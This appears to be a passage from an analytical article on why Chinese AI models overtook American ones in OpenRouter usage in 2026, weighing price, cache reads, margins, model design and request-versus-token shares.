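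Free access fits well as an explanation of the Qwen record, but domestic platforms do not, because little of their traffic goes through OpenRouter. Agents also run on American models, so they explain why token counts rose everywhere but not directly why Chinese models led. However, agents make price matter more, which favours cheaper models.

华侨网's *连续15周霸榜！中国AI大模型调用量缘何跑赢美国？* (2026) also lists cheap electricity among China's advantages, along with a more economical model design, in which leading Chinese models typically use up to about 10 percent of their parameters for each token, against 15 to 30 percent for American ones. This design lowers costs wherever the model runs. The effect of cheap electricity is harder to judge because it helps only when the servers are in China, and companies elsewhere can run the open-weight models themselves.

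*China's AI Models Just Overtook the US in Usage*, a blog post about the record week, calls the Chinese lead a real shift but attributes it mostly to price. Sinolytics compares DeepSeek V4 Flash, at $0.28 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.8, which is 89 times as expensive at $25. Few developers would save that much, because the comparison pairs a cheap, fast model with one of the most expensive, and output is a small part of an agent's tokens.

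Low prices also limit what the lead is worth. In the second week of September, open-weight models processed 72 percent of OpenRouter's tokens but received 27 percent of the spending, according to Goldman's figures, so customers paid about seven times as much per token for closed models. Open-weight models are an imperfect proxy for Chinese models, because NVIDIA's open models are American and Qwen3.6-Plus is closed, but most of the popular open models are Chinese.

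A huge token count can bring in little revenue, as DeepSeek's leading model shows. Yicai's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that about 90 percent of V4.1 Flash's tokens were cache reads, priced at around 0.6 cents per million. The updated version processed 65 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. At the same cache rate and price, nine tenths of those tokens would have cost customers about $350,000. That is less than the Qwen3.6-Plus tokens of 3 April alone would have cost at that model's later list price.

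Low prices are not necessarily subsidized, however. A survey by the bank UBS, which Yicai cites, found that most Chinese developers earn gross margins of 20 to 40 percent and do not pay to increase use of their models. If that is right, the later lead rests on a business that covers its running costs, unlike Alibaba's giveaway in April. Spending has also begun to shift toward open models, whose share of it more than doubled between early January and September as closed models' share fell from 89 percent to 73 percent.

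The November lead also came mostly from one company. Yicai's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) attributes 80.4 trillion tokens, or 72 percent of the Chinese total, to the two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It concludes that Chinese models have entered users' workflows but that foreign rivals remain highly competitive where customers pay for high-value tasks.

### Requests instead of tokens

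Chinese and other models are much closer in requests than in tokens, because a request counts the same however long its prompt is. In OpenRouter's table for the week beginning 19 October, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Qwen, MiniMax and Tencent together received 45.7 percent of requests. The remaining developers, including Xiaomi, StepFun and Moonshot AI, received 8.3 percent, so the Chinese share was between 46 and 54 percent. Five weeks earlier, Chinese models had about 69 percent of the tokens.

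OpenAI and Anthropic together had 24 percent of the requests. The second-ranked company, with 20.1 percent, is not named in the table. Google is a likely candidate because it is the only one of the three largest American developers missing from the other rows, though TypeSafe's Jev models also receive hundreds of millions of requests a week. If it is Google, the American share was at least 44 percent, and the United States and China were almost level.
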